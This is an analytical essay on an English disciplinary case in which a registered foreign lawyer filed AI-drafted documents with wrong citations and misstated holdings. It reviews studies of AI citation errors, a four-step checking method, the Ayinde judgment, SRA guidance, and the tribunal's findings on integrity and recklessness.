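Early studies found very high error rates on legal questions. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues gave models the citation and year of an American case and asked for its main holding. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of those answers by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct. They were collecting examples of misstated holdings for their own test, so 42 in 300 is not a fair estimate of the models' accuracy, but it does show that models of that time could readily misstate the holding of a real case.

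Liu and colleagues also measured false citations in drafting, which is closer to what Kumar was doing. They gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations against two case-law databases. The GPT-3.5 models got about 25% wrong. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong, but the rate rose again to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check.

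These rates leave out an important kind of error, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. By that measure, *Chan* and *James* in Kumar's Answer would count as errors, but *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* would not. The true error rates must therefore be higher than the published ones. The study also covers only American law, and all eight models are now at least a year old.

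The nearest regular measurement for current models is a general test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It has 3,000 questions across six fields, including law, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It does not require a model to draft a legal argument or find authority for a proposition. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it excludes the questions that a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than declined or answered in part.

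In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this rate at 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On the current set, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has a rate of only 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score but a hallucination rate of nearly 60%. It answers the most questions correctly, 79%, and its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12 in every 100 questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about nine. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a user cannot use it to work out how many citations in a draft are false.

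### What searching a database changes

A developer can connect a model to a database of judgments. The system searches the database and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This should prevent most errors of the kind Kumar made with *Chan* and *James*, because the right number is printed at the top of the judgment and the model only has to copy it. His two wrong numbers for *James* suggest that no such system was used for that case.

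A model that uses search can still describe a case incorrectly. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports a finding by Varun Magesh and colleagues that leading legal AI systems gave false citations in 17–33% of their answers. Their study appeared in 2025, and the products have changed since, but the problem remains. A long judgment sets out the losing side's arguments as well as the court's conclusions. A system that searched *Baxendale-Walker* for fairness would find paragraph 32, where the court only summarises the solicitor's argument. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of errors also covers systems with search.

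The same database can be used to check a finished draft, but its gaps can make genuine citations look false. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations were missing from the free American database that the checking systems used. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, apparently treating absence from the database as proof. GPT-5 looked for other sources more often and flagged 25%.

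Liu and colleagues ran these tests on excerpts from real briefs in which they had planted errors, along with some of the older misstated holdings. GPT-5, given search tools and up to 30 steps for each excerpt, found 84.4% of the errors, but fewer than half of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms (76.1% of its flags were correct) but found only 62.8% of the errors. Nearly all the systems caught most of the invented cases and mismatched names. Liu and colleagues call misstated holdings the hardest errors to detect, although GPT-5 did worse on page references, finding 52.8% of those errors and 83.2% of the misstated holdings. They attribute the difficulty with page references to databases that lack page numbers. Better data could fix that, but no database entry records whether a case supports a later lawyer's claim about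 it.

### A check in four steps

A person can run the same check by searching a free database. The order of the steps matters because each is slower than the one before and depends on having found the right judgment.

| Step | Errors caught in the Answer | Errors caught in the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the case by name | None | None |
| 2. Match the citation | *Chan*, *James* | *James* |
| 3. Search for the quoted words | No quotation identified | *James*, *Baxendale-Walker* |
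| 4. Read the holding | *Day*, *Baxendale-Walker* | *Chan*, *James*, *Baxendale-Walker* |

The first step, a search for the parties' names, exposes wholly invented cases. None of the four was invented, but the search is still the right place to start because it leads to the real judgment, which is needed for the later steps. Someone who began with the number in Kumar's Answer for *James* would find the intellectual property case and might conclude that *James* did not exist.

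The second step is to compare the citation at the top of the open judgment with the one in the draft, which takes seconds. This catches all three of Kumar's wrong numbers. The citations for *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* pass, and a hurried reader might stop there, since a correct citation looks like evidence that somebody has checked the case.

The third step is a text search for anything in quotation marks. It would not have found the word "prosecutor" in *Baxendale-Walker*. A search of *James* for the whole phrase "small category of cases" would also fail, because the quotation omits the word "residual". Searching for a shorter piece of the phrase can then find the passage and show what it really says. In *James*, the shorter search leads to a discussion of dishonesty cases, and from there to the fourth step.

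That last step means finding out what the court had to decide, what it decided, and whether the words relied on are the court's own. Sometimes the outcome alone is enough to cast doubt on a citation. The solicitors in *Day* won, so the case probably doesn't lay down a rule about sanctions, and paragraph 60 confirms this.

The error in citing *Baxendale-Walker* is harder to find. A search for "fairness" finds the word, which looks like confirmation until one reads the paragraphs around it. The case is real and Kumar's proposition was true, so neither alone would have made a lawyer suspicious, but the case does not support the proposition.

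Researchers have started to build tests for this kind of error. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) offers one, based on recent appellate decisions, that checks each claim against the case cited for it. This checking is slow for machines too. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 spent 38.9% of its actions searching or reading opinions it had already retrieved. In Kumar's case, the SRA could dismiss the first number given for *James* by saying it belonged to another case. But to show that *Baxendale-Walker* did not support Kumar, its barrister had to take the tribunal through three separate paragraphs of a judgment about costs.

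## The duty to check, and whom it binds

The SRA's barrister did this checking in April 2026, almost four weeks after Kumar filed his Answer. Under English law, the lawyer who files a document is expected to check it before filing it. The leading authority is the High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, to which the SRA referred Kumar on 8 April. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson gave the judgment on 6 June 2025, nine months before Kumar's Answer. It covers two unconnected cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which other judges had sent to the court under its "Hamid" jurisdiction, the power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it.

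### The two cases

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council in London for not housing him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in pupillage, the training period for new barristers. She cited five cases that do not exist. The reference she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates, a mismatch like the one in Kumar's first reference for *James*. She also wrote that the council had to provide interim accommodation, although the statute says only that it "may".

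When the council's solicitor asked about the five cases, Forey drafted a reply dismissing the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". Haringey Law Centre had instructed her, and its solicitor in charge, Victor Amadigwe, approved the draft, asking only for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we". Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the Law Centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs.

Neither court found that Forey had used AI. She denied it, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the High Court's view, she had either deliberately cited invented cases or used AI and lied about it in a witness statement, and both would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and others might have failed to train and supervise her. It referred her to the barristers' regulator and Amadigwe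 to the SRA.

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or support the point made. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and Hussain had relied on it without checking. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was reading the papers.

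The High Court accepted that Hussain had not known the cases were false. Contempt requires knowing that the material is false, or at least lacking an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness was not enough. But the court called his conduct a "lamentable failure" to meet a basic requirement and referred him and his firm to the SRA. The court also found it extraordinary that a lawyer had depended on his client for legal research.

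### What the court required

In paragraph 7 the High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research has a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them in professional work. Its examples of such sources were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Asking the AI system again does not satisfy this duty. In *Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 case summarised in the judgment's appendix, a New York lawyer who was ordered to produce the cases he had cited asked ChatGPT to summarise them. Kumar made the same mistake on a smaller scale in his email of 9 April.

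The duty also covers research that somebody else has done. In paragraph 8 the court said that a lawyer who uses AI output is as responsible for it as for the work of a trainee or pupil, or for information from an internet search.

Being right about the law does not help the lawyer either. Forey argued that the principles in her document were sound and that other cases supported them, and her side compared the false citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point". The comparison fits Kumar's use of *Baxendale-Walker* rather well, since the SRA does have to act fairly. But a citation is there so that the judge and the other side can check the argument, and they cannot check a point about fairness against a judgment about costs.

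In paragraph 9, the court wanted heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators to take "practical and effective measures" to make lawyers comply, because misuse of AI threatens the administration of justice. It had already noted that there was no shortage of guidance. At the end of the judgment, it said that guidance alone was insufficient and asked the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court to consider urgently what more to do. The tribunal in Kumar's case describes this as an invitation to "the legal regulatory bodies". That description fits paragraph 9 better than the closing request, since the Law Society and the Bar Council represent lawyers and leave day-to-day regulation to others.

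Under paragraph 29, a court that receives false citations from a lawyer will probably find that the lawyer has broken a professional rule and that a referral to the regulator is appropriate, whether or not AI was the cause. A public rebuke will rarely be enough. The court can also order costs, strike out the case, start contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, refer the matter to the police. Its choice depends partly on how the false material came to be submitted and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Kumar's case needed no referral because the regulator was already the opposing party.

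### Kumar's reasons for being outside the duty

Kumar told the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal that he had not believed *Ayinde* applied to him, because he was a registered foreign lawyer (RFL) and not a solicitor. He also described himself as an unqualified lawyer, although RFLs must be qualified abroad. The tribunal answered that he was a regulated individual who had to comply with the standards of his profession.

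The tribunal could have said more. Forey was a barrister, so the High Court was plainly not thinking only of solicitors. In paragraph 9 it said it wanted measures to reach everyone providing legal services in England and Wales, "whenever and wherever they were qualified to do so". Those quoted words clearly cover foreign lawyers, but when the tribunal quoted the sentence, it replaced them with an ellipsis.

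When the tribunal quoted paragraph 7 of *Ayinde*, on research used "in the course of their professional work", it also left out that phrase, which might have helped Kumar. He argued that he was not in practice when he wrote the Answer and the email, and that he considered himself a member of the public. At one point he said he had been out of practice for three or four years. Paragraph 9 concerns people "currently providing legal services". A man defending himself, with no client and no job as a lawyer, can argue that neither phrase describes what he was doing. The tribunal's only direct reply was again that he was a regulated individual.

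That reply is probably enough, because the SRA charged Kumar under its own rules and not under *Ayinde*. Paragraph 1.4 of the Code forbids misleading "your clients, the court or others", and paragraph 2.4 covers statements "to the court or others". Neither requires the lawyer to have a client. The tribunal later said, more broadly, "A lawyer is always responsible for the accuracy of his or her output." Kumar was also asking to stay on the register, which is hard to reconcile with arguing that the duties attached to it had lapsed.

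Courts have held a legal background against people with weaker ties to the profession than Kumar, who had not yet been struck off. In *Venkateshwarlu Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), a former solicitor represented himself in a High Court appeal against being struck off and cited 25 cases that did not exist. Mr Justice Fordham threw out the grounds of appeal as an abuse of process, and noted that they came from "someone who was previously a practising solicitor".

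Kumar also said that he was used to being supervised, which may well be true given the limits on an RFL's work. In *Ayinde*, a paralegal at the Law Centre escaped all blame because she had passed every query to the solicitor or the barrister and followed the solicitor's instructions. But Kumar was writing in his own name in his own case, so nobody else was going to read the Answer before the SRA and the tribunal did. His position was closer to that of Forey, who said that nobody had checked her written work in the second half of her pupillage. The court took possible failures of supervision into account when it decided against contempt proceedings, but it still referred her.

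Kumar also said he did not know what was going on in the legal world, had been "unaware of recent regulatory warnings", and had "mistakenly believed" that AI was a "lawful drafting aid". The tribunal treated his insistence on that belief as a persistent lack of insight. That criticism needs qualifying, because AI is a lawful drafting aid. The High Court called it a useful tool in litigation, and the SRA allows firms to use it. Kumar's mistake was to file its output without checking it.

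Ignorance might explain the Answer, but it cannot explain the email of 9 April, because by then Kumar had the SRA's letter, which named *Ayinde*. He could have read the judgment online for free and found in paragraph 7 what to do next.

Kumar's last excuse, in his email of 13 April, was that he lacked the expertise to verify the AI's output. The tribunal did not address this separately, but it found that he had failed to take proper steps to make sure his work was accurate or that his tools were reliable. Forey had similarly blamed a lack of textbooks and paid databases. The High Court gave this marginal weight at most, because she could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library. Kumar's excuse is worse in one respect, because someone who knows he cannot check a legal argument has good reason to leave it out, and one set of his citations had already failed.

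### Who receives the error, and who made it

Kumar filed the Answer with the tribunal but sent the email only to the SRA, the regulator. The tribunal acknowledged that it was a body created by statute, not a court, but it agreed with the SRA that there is "no distinction in principle" between a lawyer sending such material to a regulator, to a disciplinary tribunal and to a court.

This was the broader way to reach the result. Paragraph 1.4 covers misleading the court "or others", and a regulator is obviously one of the others. The judgment's list of charges mentions only "the Court", which makes the status of the tribunal and the SRA look important. The tribunal's broader reasoning matters more for lawyers who write to the SRA about a complaint and suppose that a letter needs less care than a court document.

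The tribunal also declined to make a special rule for AI. It said the issue was a lawyer's duty in litigation, and the same problem could arise from an ordinary search engine or from another person's work for which the lawyer was responsible. In *Al-Haroun*, that other person was the client. Search engines are now difficult to separate from AI, so a lawyer can pick up an invented case without opening a chatbot. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, a 2025 High Court case, one document cited a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the judge observed that Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results, could reproduce the false reference.

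### The SRA's guidance, before and after

The tribunal listed three SRA publications that were available when Kumar filed his Answer. It did not quote from them or explain what each contributed, and they are not equally useful.

The SRA's November 2023 *Risk Outlook report* warned that AI-drafted legal arguments had already included non-existent cases. It added that such errors could lead firms to mislead the courts inadvertently, and that firms would still need to check the output and remained accountable for it.

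The June 2025 item, the SRA's *Innovation* (2025), is a web page for a recorded event about technology in law firms. It advertises practical advice on supervision and governance but does not mention false citations. The item that the tribunal dates to February 2026, the SRA's *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology*, is mostly about choosing software, overseeing its use and protecting clients' data, and it does not warn about invented cases either. Kumar could fairly have said that two of the three items would not have helped him, but the 2023 report and *Ayinde* would have.

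The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) is much more direct, but it came too late to apply to Kumar's case. It is dated 17 August, more than four months after his email, 19 days after the hearing and eight days before the date of the written judgment. The tribunal did not include it in its list or judge him by it.

The notice covers false information in documents for courts and others, and the risk of exposing clients' confidential information by entering it into AI tools. The SRA tells lawyers to be sure that every case they name is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Kumar's four cases were genuine, but each would have failed at least one of the other tests. The SRA also says that reliance on AI output "would not be a suitable defence" for a lawyer who puts false citations before a court.

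None of this creates a new duty. The SRA ties its advice to existing paragraphs of the Code, including 1.4 and 2.4, which it had already used against Kumar. But the notice makes it much harder for lawyers to plead ignorance, because the SRA warns that those who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action. The SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal, and in June it had expanded its supervision guidance to cover AI.

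The notice does not fully rule out the argument Kumar tried to use. It applies to everyone the SRA regulates, but it describes its subject as the use of AI "in the provision of legal services". An unemployed registered lawyer defending himself could still argue that he was not providing services to anyone. The reply, as in Kumar's case, would rest on the Code.

### People without a lawyer

Kumar would have had a duty to check his citations even if the tribunal had treated him as a member of the public, as he argued it should. In *D (A Child) (Recusal)* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, a mother without a lawyer had used AI to help prepare a document asking a judge to withdraw from her case, and some of its citations did not exist. The Law Society Gazette reported that Lord Justice Baker said all parties, represented or not, must ensure that the cases they cite are genuine and "provide authority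 for the proposition advanced". Anyone who cited *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* as Kumar did would have breached that standard.

Baker still found it understandable that people without lawyers turn to AI, and he cleared the mother of any intention to mislead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* says the practical reason for treating such people differently is that they may not know that a case is false or how to look one up. Mrs Harber, who appealed against a tax penalty in 2023, had not heard of the free websites where the tribunal searched for the nine invented decisions she had cited. In *Taiwo*, where a lay representative was responsible, the judge called false citations "just as unsatisfactory" when they come from someone without a lawyer. But Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* says the sanction need not be the same as for a registered lawyer.

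The courts have treated litigants without lawyers in quite different ways, and legal training is one factor that counts against them.

| Who | Legal background | What they cited | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Zzaman, a taxpayer | None mentioned | Real cases that did not support his argument | The tribunal warned about using AI without human checks |
| The mother in *D (A Child)* | None mentioned | Cases that did not exist | The Court of Appeal absolved her of any intention to mislead |
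| The appellants in *Olsen* | None mentioned | One invented Court of Appeal decision | The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings |
| Layla Parsons | Non-practising barrister | Four cases that did not exist | The judge named her in his ruling |
| Bandla | Struck-off solicitor | 25 cases that did not exist | The judge struck out his grounds of appeal |
| Kumar | RFL, not in practice | Four real cases with wrong references or holdings | The tribunal found misconduct |

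Parsons's status was the closest to Kumar's. According to Legal Futures' *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*, she was first a lay advocate for a mother in a family case and then represented herself, while holding herself out as a lawyer. The judge accepted that she had not meant to mislead the court, but named her despite her objections. Zzaman's filing was the closest to Kumar's, because the cases he cited were real too. He received a warning and advice on writing better prompts. The High Court later disagreed with part of that advice, saying in *Ayinde* that telling an AI tool not to answer when unsure would not materially reduce the risk.

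Formal rules for people without lawyers may take a while. The Civil Justice Council is an advisory body, and the proposals in its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) concern lawyers and expert witnesses. Local Government Lawyer's *Court documents and AI* notes that the council left out litigants in person (people who represent themselves), who may be considered separately.

Kumar had some of the difficulties that make judges lenient with people who represent themselves. He said he could not afford a lawyer, and he was defending his own livelihood. But he had practised law, he knew what a precedent was for, and the SRA had told him which of his citations were wrong. Because he was registered, his regulator could also bring a disciplinary charge over a bad citation, a risk that Zzaman and the mother in *D (A Child)* never faced.

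## How false citations became misconduct without dishonesty

The SRA accused Kumar of misleading the tribunal and his regulator, but it did not allege dishonesty or charge him under Principle 4, its separate rule on honesty. To prove dishonesty, it would have had to show what Kumar actually knew or believed about his citations when he sent them, and that his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The tribunal repeatedly reminded Kumar, who kept denying dishonesty, that nobody had alleged it.

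The choice limited what the tribunal in Kumar's case could find. In a 2014 case, an in-house lawyer at a newspaper had let a court believe that a reporter had identified someone only by lawful means, when the reporter had also got into the person's email account. According to Blake Morgan's *Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority 2014 EWHC 2974 Admin*, the disciplinary tribunal found that the lawyer had "knowingly" allowed this, but said it was not finding him dishonest. The High Court held that the tribunal could not do both, and substituted a finding of recklessness. So the panel in Kumar's case could find that he had misled people through recklessness or carelessness, but not that he had known his citations were false.

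### How serious a breach must be

The tribunal first considered seriousness, on which the Court of Appeal had just ruled in *Dentons UK and Middle East LLP v Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd* (Bean, Baker and Zacaroli, 2026). That judgment came on 27 April, after Kumar had sent both documents but before the SRA added the AI charge.

*Dentons* was about money laundering checks. The law firm had acted in 38 matters for a foreign bank's chairman or entities associated with him, including the purchase of a property for nearly £8 million. Because he held a prominent public position, regulations required the firm to take adequate measures to find out where his wealth came from. It relied on a colleague from its international practice, who had never asked him. The disciplinary tribunal found that the firm had broken the regulations but dismissed the case because the breach was inadvertent and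 the firm's systems were sound. In the High Court, Mrs Justice Lang disagreed. The SRA's rules required firms to comply with their legal obligations, this firm had not, and in her view the inadvertence and the sound systems mattered only to the penalty.

The Court of Appeal tested that reading with an example in which inspectors find that a law firm lacks the right firefighting equipment in offices it owns. The SRA's barrister accepted that, if the SRA prosecuted, the tribunal would have to find a breach of the professional rules. The judges thought this went much too far. For decades the courts had reserved professional misconduct for serious failings, and the SRA's own procedures allowed it to send only serious cases to the tribunal. The judges concluded that a failing must be serious to breach the SRA Principles or the mandatory parts of its Code.

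Under paragraph 120, the tribunal must ask whether "competent and reputable solicitors" would consider the conduct serious enough to count as professional misconduct. The judges gave weight to the stigma of such a finding and to the SRA's expertise in making the first assessment. They rejected an older Scottish formula, "serious, culpable and reprehensible", because it looked like three separate requirements. But Dentons did not win outright. The judges had difficulty seeing why the breach was "entirely inadvertent", and sent the case to a new panel to apply the test to the same facts.

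Bean and colleagues took much of their reasoning from *Day*, a leading case on when a lawyer's mistake becomes misconduct. They quote the High Court's view that a disciplinary charge of this kind ordinarily needs "some inherent seriousness and culpability". They also recount how Anna Crowther, then a trainee at Leigh Day, threw away a handwritten translation that mattered to a public inquiry. She had typed an exact copy first, and the tribunal found that she had not even been negligent. *Day* was one of the four cases Kumar had miscited. He had cited it for a rule about sanctions, although it addressed the question he faced on the AI charge.

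The tribunal applied the test briefly. It called the misconduct's seriousness "self-evident" because the AI charge concerned a lawyer's duty not to mislead a court or tribunal. But an important duty can be broken in minor ways. The rules against money laundering are also important, and the Court of Appeal still wanted a panel to decide how serious the breach in *Dentons* was.

A better reason appears in the judgment's section on sanction, where the tribunal stresses that Kumar repeated his errors after the SRA had explained them. Competent and reputable solicitors might disagree about whether to excuse one careless document from an unemployed man defending himself, but few would excuse a second written the day after the regulator complained about the first.

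### Integrity as a higher standard than honesty

The tribunal referred to paragraphs 97 to 107 of *Wingate* for the meaning of integrity. The Court of Appeal decided that case in March 2018 together with *SRA v Malins*, in which Malins had backdated a letter so that his side could claim an insurance fee from an opponent. Wingate was a partner who had signed a loan agreement that allowed his firm to spend the money only on litigation. He knew the firm would not follow those terms, but expected a less onerous agreement to replace them. The SRA was not alleging dishonesty by the time the case reached the Court of Appeal, but the court still found that he had acted without integrity.

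In *Malins*, Mr Justice Mostyn had held that dishonesty and lack of integrity were the same thing. Lord Justice Jackson rejected this, as 2 Hare Court's *Newsflash Professional Discipline 21st Mar 2018* (2018) reports. Hailsham Chambers' *Wingate v SRA [2018] EWCA Civ 366* (2018) quotes his distinction. Honesty is a basic moral quality that society expects of everyone, and mainly involves telling the truth about important matters and respecting other people's property. Integrity is "a more nebulous concept". For a professional, it means keeping to the profession's ethical standards, which can demand more than honesty does.

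Jackson's first example is close to Kumar's case. In paragraph 100, which 33 Bedford Row's *Solicitor standards* reproduces, he says that a solicitor negotiating or a barrister addressing a judge must take particular care not to mislead, and must be "even more scrupulous about accuracy than a member of the general public". His other examples, some of which Kingsley Napley's *The quality of integrity* (2018) discusses, include *Brett*, which involved recklessly but not dishonestly letting a court be misled, and *Chan*, another of the cases Kumar had cited in his own favour.

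Legal Futures' *A solicitor's integrity means ethical rather than just honest behaviour* reports Jackson's warning that integrity does not require professionals to be "paragons of virtue". The High Court added another limit in *Beckwith*, a 2020 case about a solicitor's private life. The SRA's *Acting with integrity*, which applies to registered foreign lawyers as well as solicitors, says that a finding should rest on a specific rule wherever possible, and that the conduct must be relevant to the person's practice of the profession. The SRA could meet both conditions against Kumar. It had charged him under two paragraphs of the Code, and although he was not in practice at the time, writing legal argument for a tribunal is a large part of many lawyers' work.

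Mostyn (2019) had to apply Jackson's distinction a year later, in *Adetoye v The Solicitors Regulation Authority*, and found it puzzling. He reasoned that if integrity is a higher standard than honesty, lacking it must be worse than being dishonest. Yet tribunals punish dishonesty more heavily. The puzzle disappears because a higher standard is easier to miss. Someone can fall short of it while remaining honest, and that is normally a lesser failing than dishonesty.

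*Adetoye* is also a close parallel to Kumar's case. Adetoye, a law firm partner, had signed court documents that claimed unpaid fees from a former client and were not accurate or true. He admitted the facts and recklessness, but denied dishonesty and lack of integrity. The tribunal accepted that he had not been dishonest but found that he had lacked integrity, because he had failed to be "scrupulously accurate in his dealings with the court". In another document he had taken limited information at face value, much as Kumar did with his AI system's output.

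Adetoye's false statements were about facts, though, and he had signed a declaration that they were true. Kumar's were about published judgments, which his opponents could check. That made his errors less dangerous, but his own failure to check harder to excuse. Adetoye appealed only against his sanction, so the High Court did not have to decide whether the finding on integrity was right.

### The five rules

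The SRA relied on three Principles and two paragraphs of the Code. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal records Kumar's response to each, and its own conclusion, as follows.

| Rule | Kumar's response | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 1: uphold the rule of law and the administration of justice | Accepted a breach | Proved |
| Principle 2: uphold public trust | Accepted that he had created a risk of disrepute, but denied a breach | Proved |
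| Principle 5: act with integrity | Denied "a lack of subjective ethical integrity" | Proved |
| Paragraph 1.4: do not mislead | Denied a breach | Proved |
| Paragraph 2.4: put forward only what is properly arguable | Denied a breach | Proved for *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* only |

Principle 1 was the easiest for the tribunal to decide. The SRA argued that Kumar had failed to uphold the administration of justice by submitting misleading material to the tribunal and to the SRA itself. It cited its own guidance that a solicitor is likely to breach the principle by misleading a court, or by knowingly or recklessly allowing others to mislead it. The tribunal at one point records only that Kumar accepted the importance of this duty and argued that he had done no lasting harm, but later says that he accepted the breach itself.

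The SRA argued under Principle 2 that the public would not expect a lawyer to use false citations before a tribunal or with a regulator, and that public knowledge of such conduct carried a "very real risk" of disrepute. Kumar said he deeply regretted that his "technological negligence" had created such a risk. This more or less conceded the SRA's point, although he still denied the breach.

The finding under paragraph 1.4 is harder to explain. The paragraph covers both misleading and attempting to mislead, and the SRA said that Kumar had done one or the other. An attempt normally implies intention, which the SRA had not alleged. It is also unclear whether he deceived anyone, because Hitchens found the errors before the tribunal had relied on them. The finding makes most sense if a lawyer can mislead by presenting false material as reliable, whether or not the reader believes it. This is an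 inference, because the tribunal does not say which part of the rule Kumar broke. It also does not directly answer his argument that the rule requires a conscious attempt to mislead, although *Brett* suggests that recklessness can be enough.

### Wrong numbers and wrong holdings

The tribunal applied the seriousness threshold in Kumar's favour once, holding in its summary that typographical errors in case citations were not serious enough to amount to misconduct. It did not list the errors, but they were probably the wrong reference numbers.

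"Typographical" is a generous word for the wrong numbers, because they came from Kumar's failure to check what the AI produced, not from mistyping. They affect a reader much as a typing slip would, however, since the parties' names still lead to the right judgment. It seems sensible not to discipline lawyers for every wrong number, but one can still be evidence of a more serious failing, because it suggests that the writer never opened the judgment.

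Paragraph 2.4 required a different argument. When the panel questioned Hitchens about it, he conceded that a citation error alone would not make a case unarguable. He said *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* were different because Kumar had relied on them for propositions they did not support.

The difference lies in what happens when someone corrects the mistake. Suppose a lawyer cites *James* for the rule that a tribunal should consider mental health when deciding whether circumstances are exceptional, but gives the wrong number for the case. The judge can still find the case by name, read it and accept the argument, and correcting the number does not weaken that argument.

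Kumar's use of *Day* cannot be corrected that way, because the judgment contains no ruling on sanction. He could have supported the point only by finding another authority, and that would have been a different submission.

Paragraph 2.4 covers "assertions" and "statements" as well as legal points, and these can include a statement about what a court decided. Kumar had written that *Baxendale-Walker* "established" the duty of fairness, which nobody who had read the judgment could properly argue. His legal points about fairness and proportionality were arguable, so if paragraph 2.4 concerned only those points, neither citation would have broken it. The wider reading is better because otherwise a lawyer could cite any case for any uncontroversial rule without breaking the paragraph. The tribunal calls both citations "unarguable submissions" without discussing this question.

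In the email of 9 April, Kumar cited *Chan* for a rule about health that, according to Hitchens, it does not support. By the tribunal's reasoning, that citation should have been unarguable too, but the tribunal names only *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*. It probably did so because it adopted Hitchens's answer, which it repeats almost word for word, and he had mentioned only those two. Since Kumar had apparently dropped *Day* by the time of the email, the breach of paragraph 2.4 in that document rests on *Baxendale-Walker* alone.

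### Incompetence, recklessness and ill health

Kumar's main defence was that he had acted honestly throughout. In his formal reply, he attributed the errors to incompetence and poor judgment, caused by severe health difficulties, but also to recklessness, which *Wingate* treats very differently from incompetence.

Incompetence can be a good answer to a charge of lacking integrity. In paragraph 105 of *Wingate*, Jackson describes a solicitor "acting carelessly, but with integrity". Such a solicitor damages public trust, in breach of what is now Principle 2, only if the carelessness goes beyond ordinary negligence to "manifest incompetence". Jackson adds in the next paragraph that all professionals sometimes make negligent slips. The tribunal said it had considered this part of *Wingate*, but it never discusses these passages. Kumar could sensibly have relied on them to admit manifest incompetence,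 accept a breach of Principle 2 and contest only Principle 5.

Recklessness is a recognised way to lack integrity without being dishonest. The SRA lists reckless disregard of the rules, including indifference to what they are, among its usual grounds for action. One of its examples is a solicitor who made improper payments from his clients' money. Lady Justice Sharp, who later gave the judgment in *Ayinde*, said he "neither thought nor cared" about what the rules required. By admitting recklessness, Kumar conceded much of what the SRA needed to prove.

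He may not have meant to. Lawyers often use "reckless" for someone who sees a risk and takes it anyway, as Mr Justice Morris did in another of the SRA's examples. Kumar said he had been unaware of the warnings about AI, and a person cannot consciously take a risk he does not know about. But Morris also said that a solicitor can lack integrity without being reckless, so being unaware of the risk would not have been a complete defence.

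The argument from incompetence is much stronger for the Answer than for the email. The SRA makes an exception for people who mislead others through "simple error" and correct it as soon as they learn of it. Its letter of 8 April gave Kumar the chance to do that. If he had read the four judgments and withdrawn what they did not support, he could have argued that the exception covered him, although the SRA might have replied that filing a whole document unchecked is not a simple error.

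Instead he used AI again, knowing it had already produced false citations in the same case. He either took a risk he could see or did not care whether the new citations were right. That is hard to describe as carelessness consistent with integrity. The tribunal nevertheless found a breach of Principle 5 without distinguishing between the two documents.

Mrs Justice Carr held in *Williams v SRA* (2017) that courts judge a lack of integrity objectively, and that it "does not require the subjective element of conscious wrongdoing". Kumar's denial of "a lack of subjective ethical integrity" was therefore irrelevant. Ill health does not change the test, though it may explain why a lawyer fell below the standard and may affect the sanction.

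### What Kumar admitted and what he denied

In its main conclusion on the AI charge, at paragraph 19.50 of its judgment, the tribunal found breaches of Principles 1, 2 and 5 and of paragraph 1.4 "on the basis of the Respondent's admissions". But it had recorded in paragraph 19.45 that Kumar accepted only the breach of Principle 1 and denied the others, so the conclusion, read literally, does not follow.

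The tribunal does not explain this, but it probably meant his admissions of fact. A driver can admit doing 50 miles an hour through a village and deny that it was dangerous. The court then needs no evidence about the speed, but it still has to decide whether the driving was dangerous. Kumar had admitted that he twice sent unchecked AI output containing false citations. Whether this showed a lack of integrity or misled anyone was a question of judgment, and he had conceded very little on that question.

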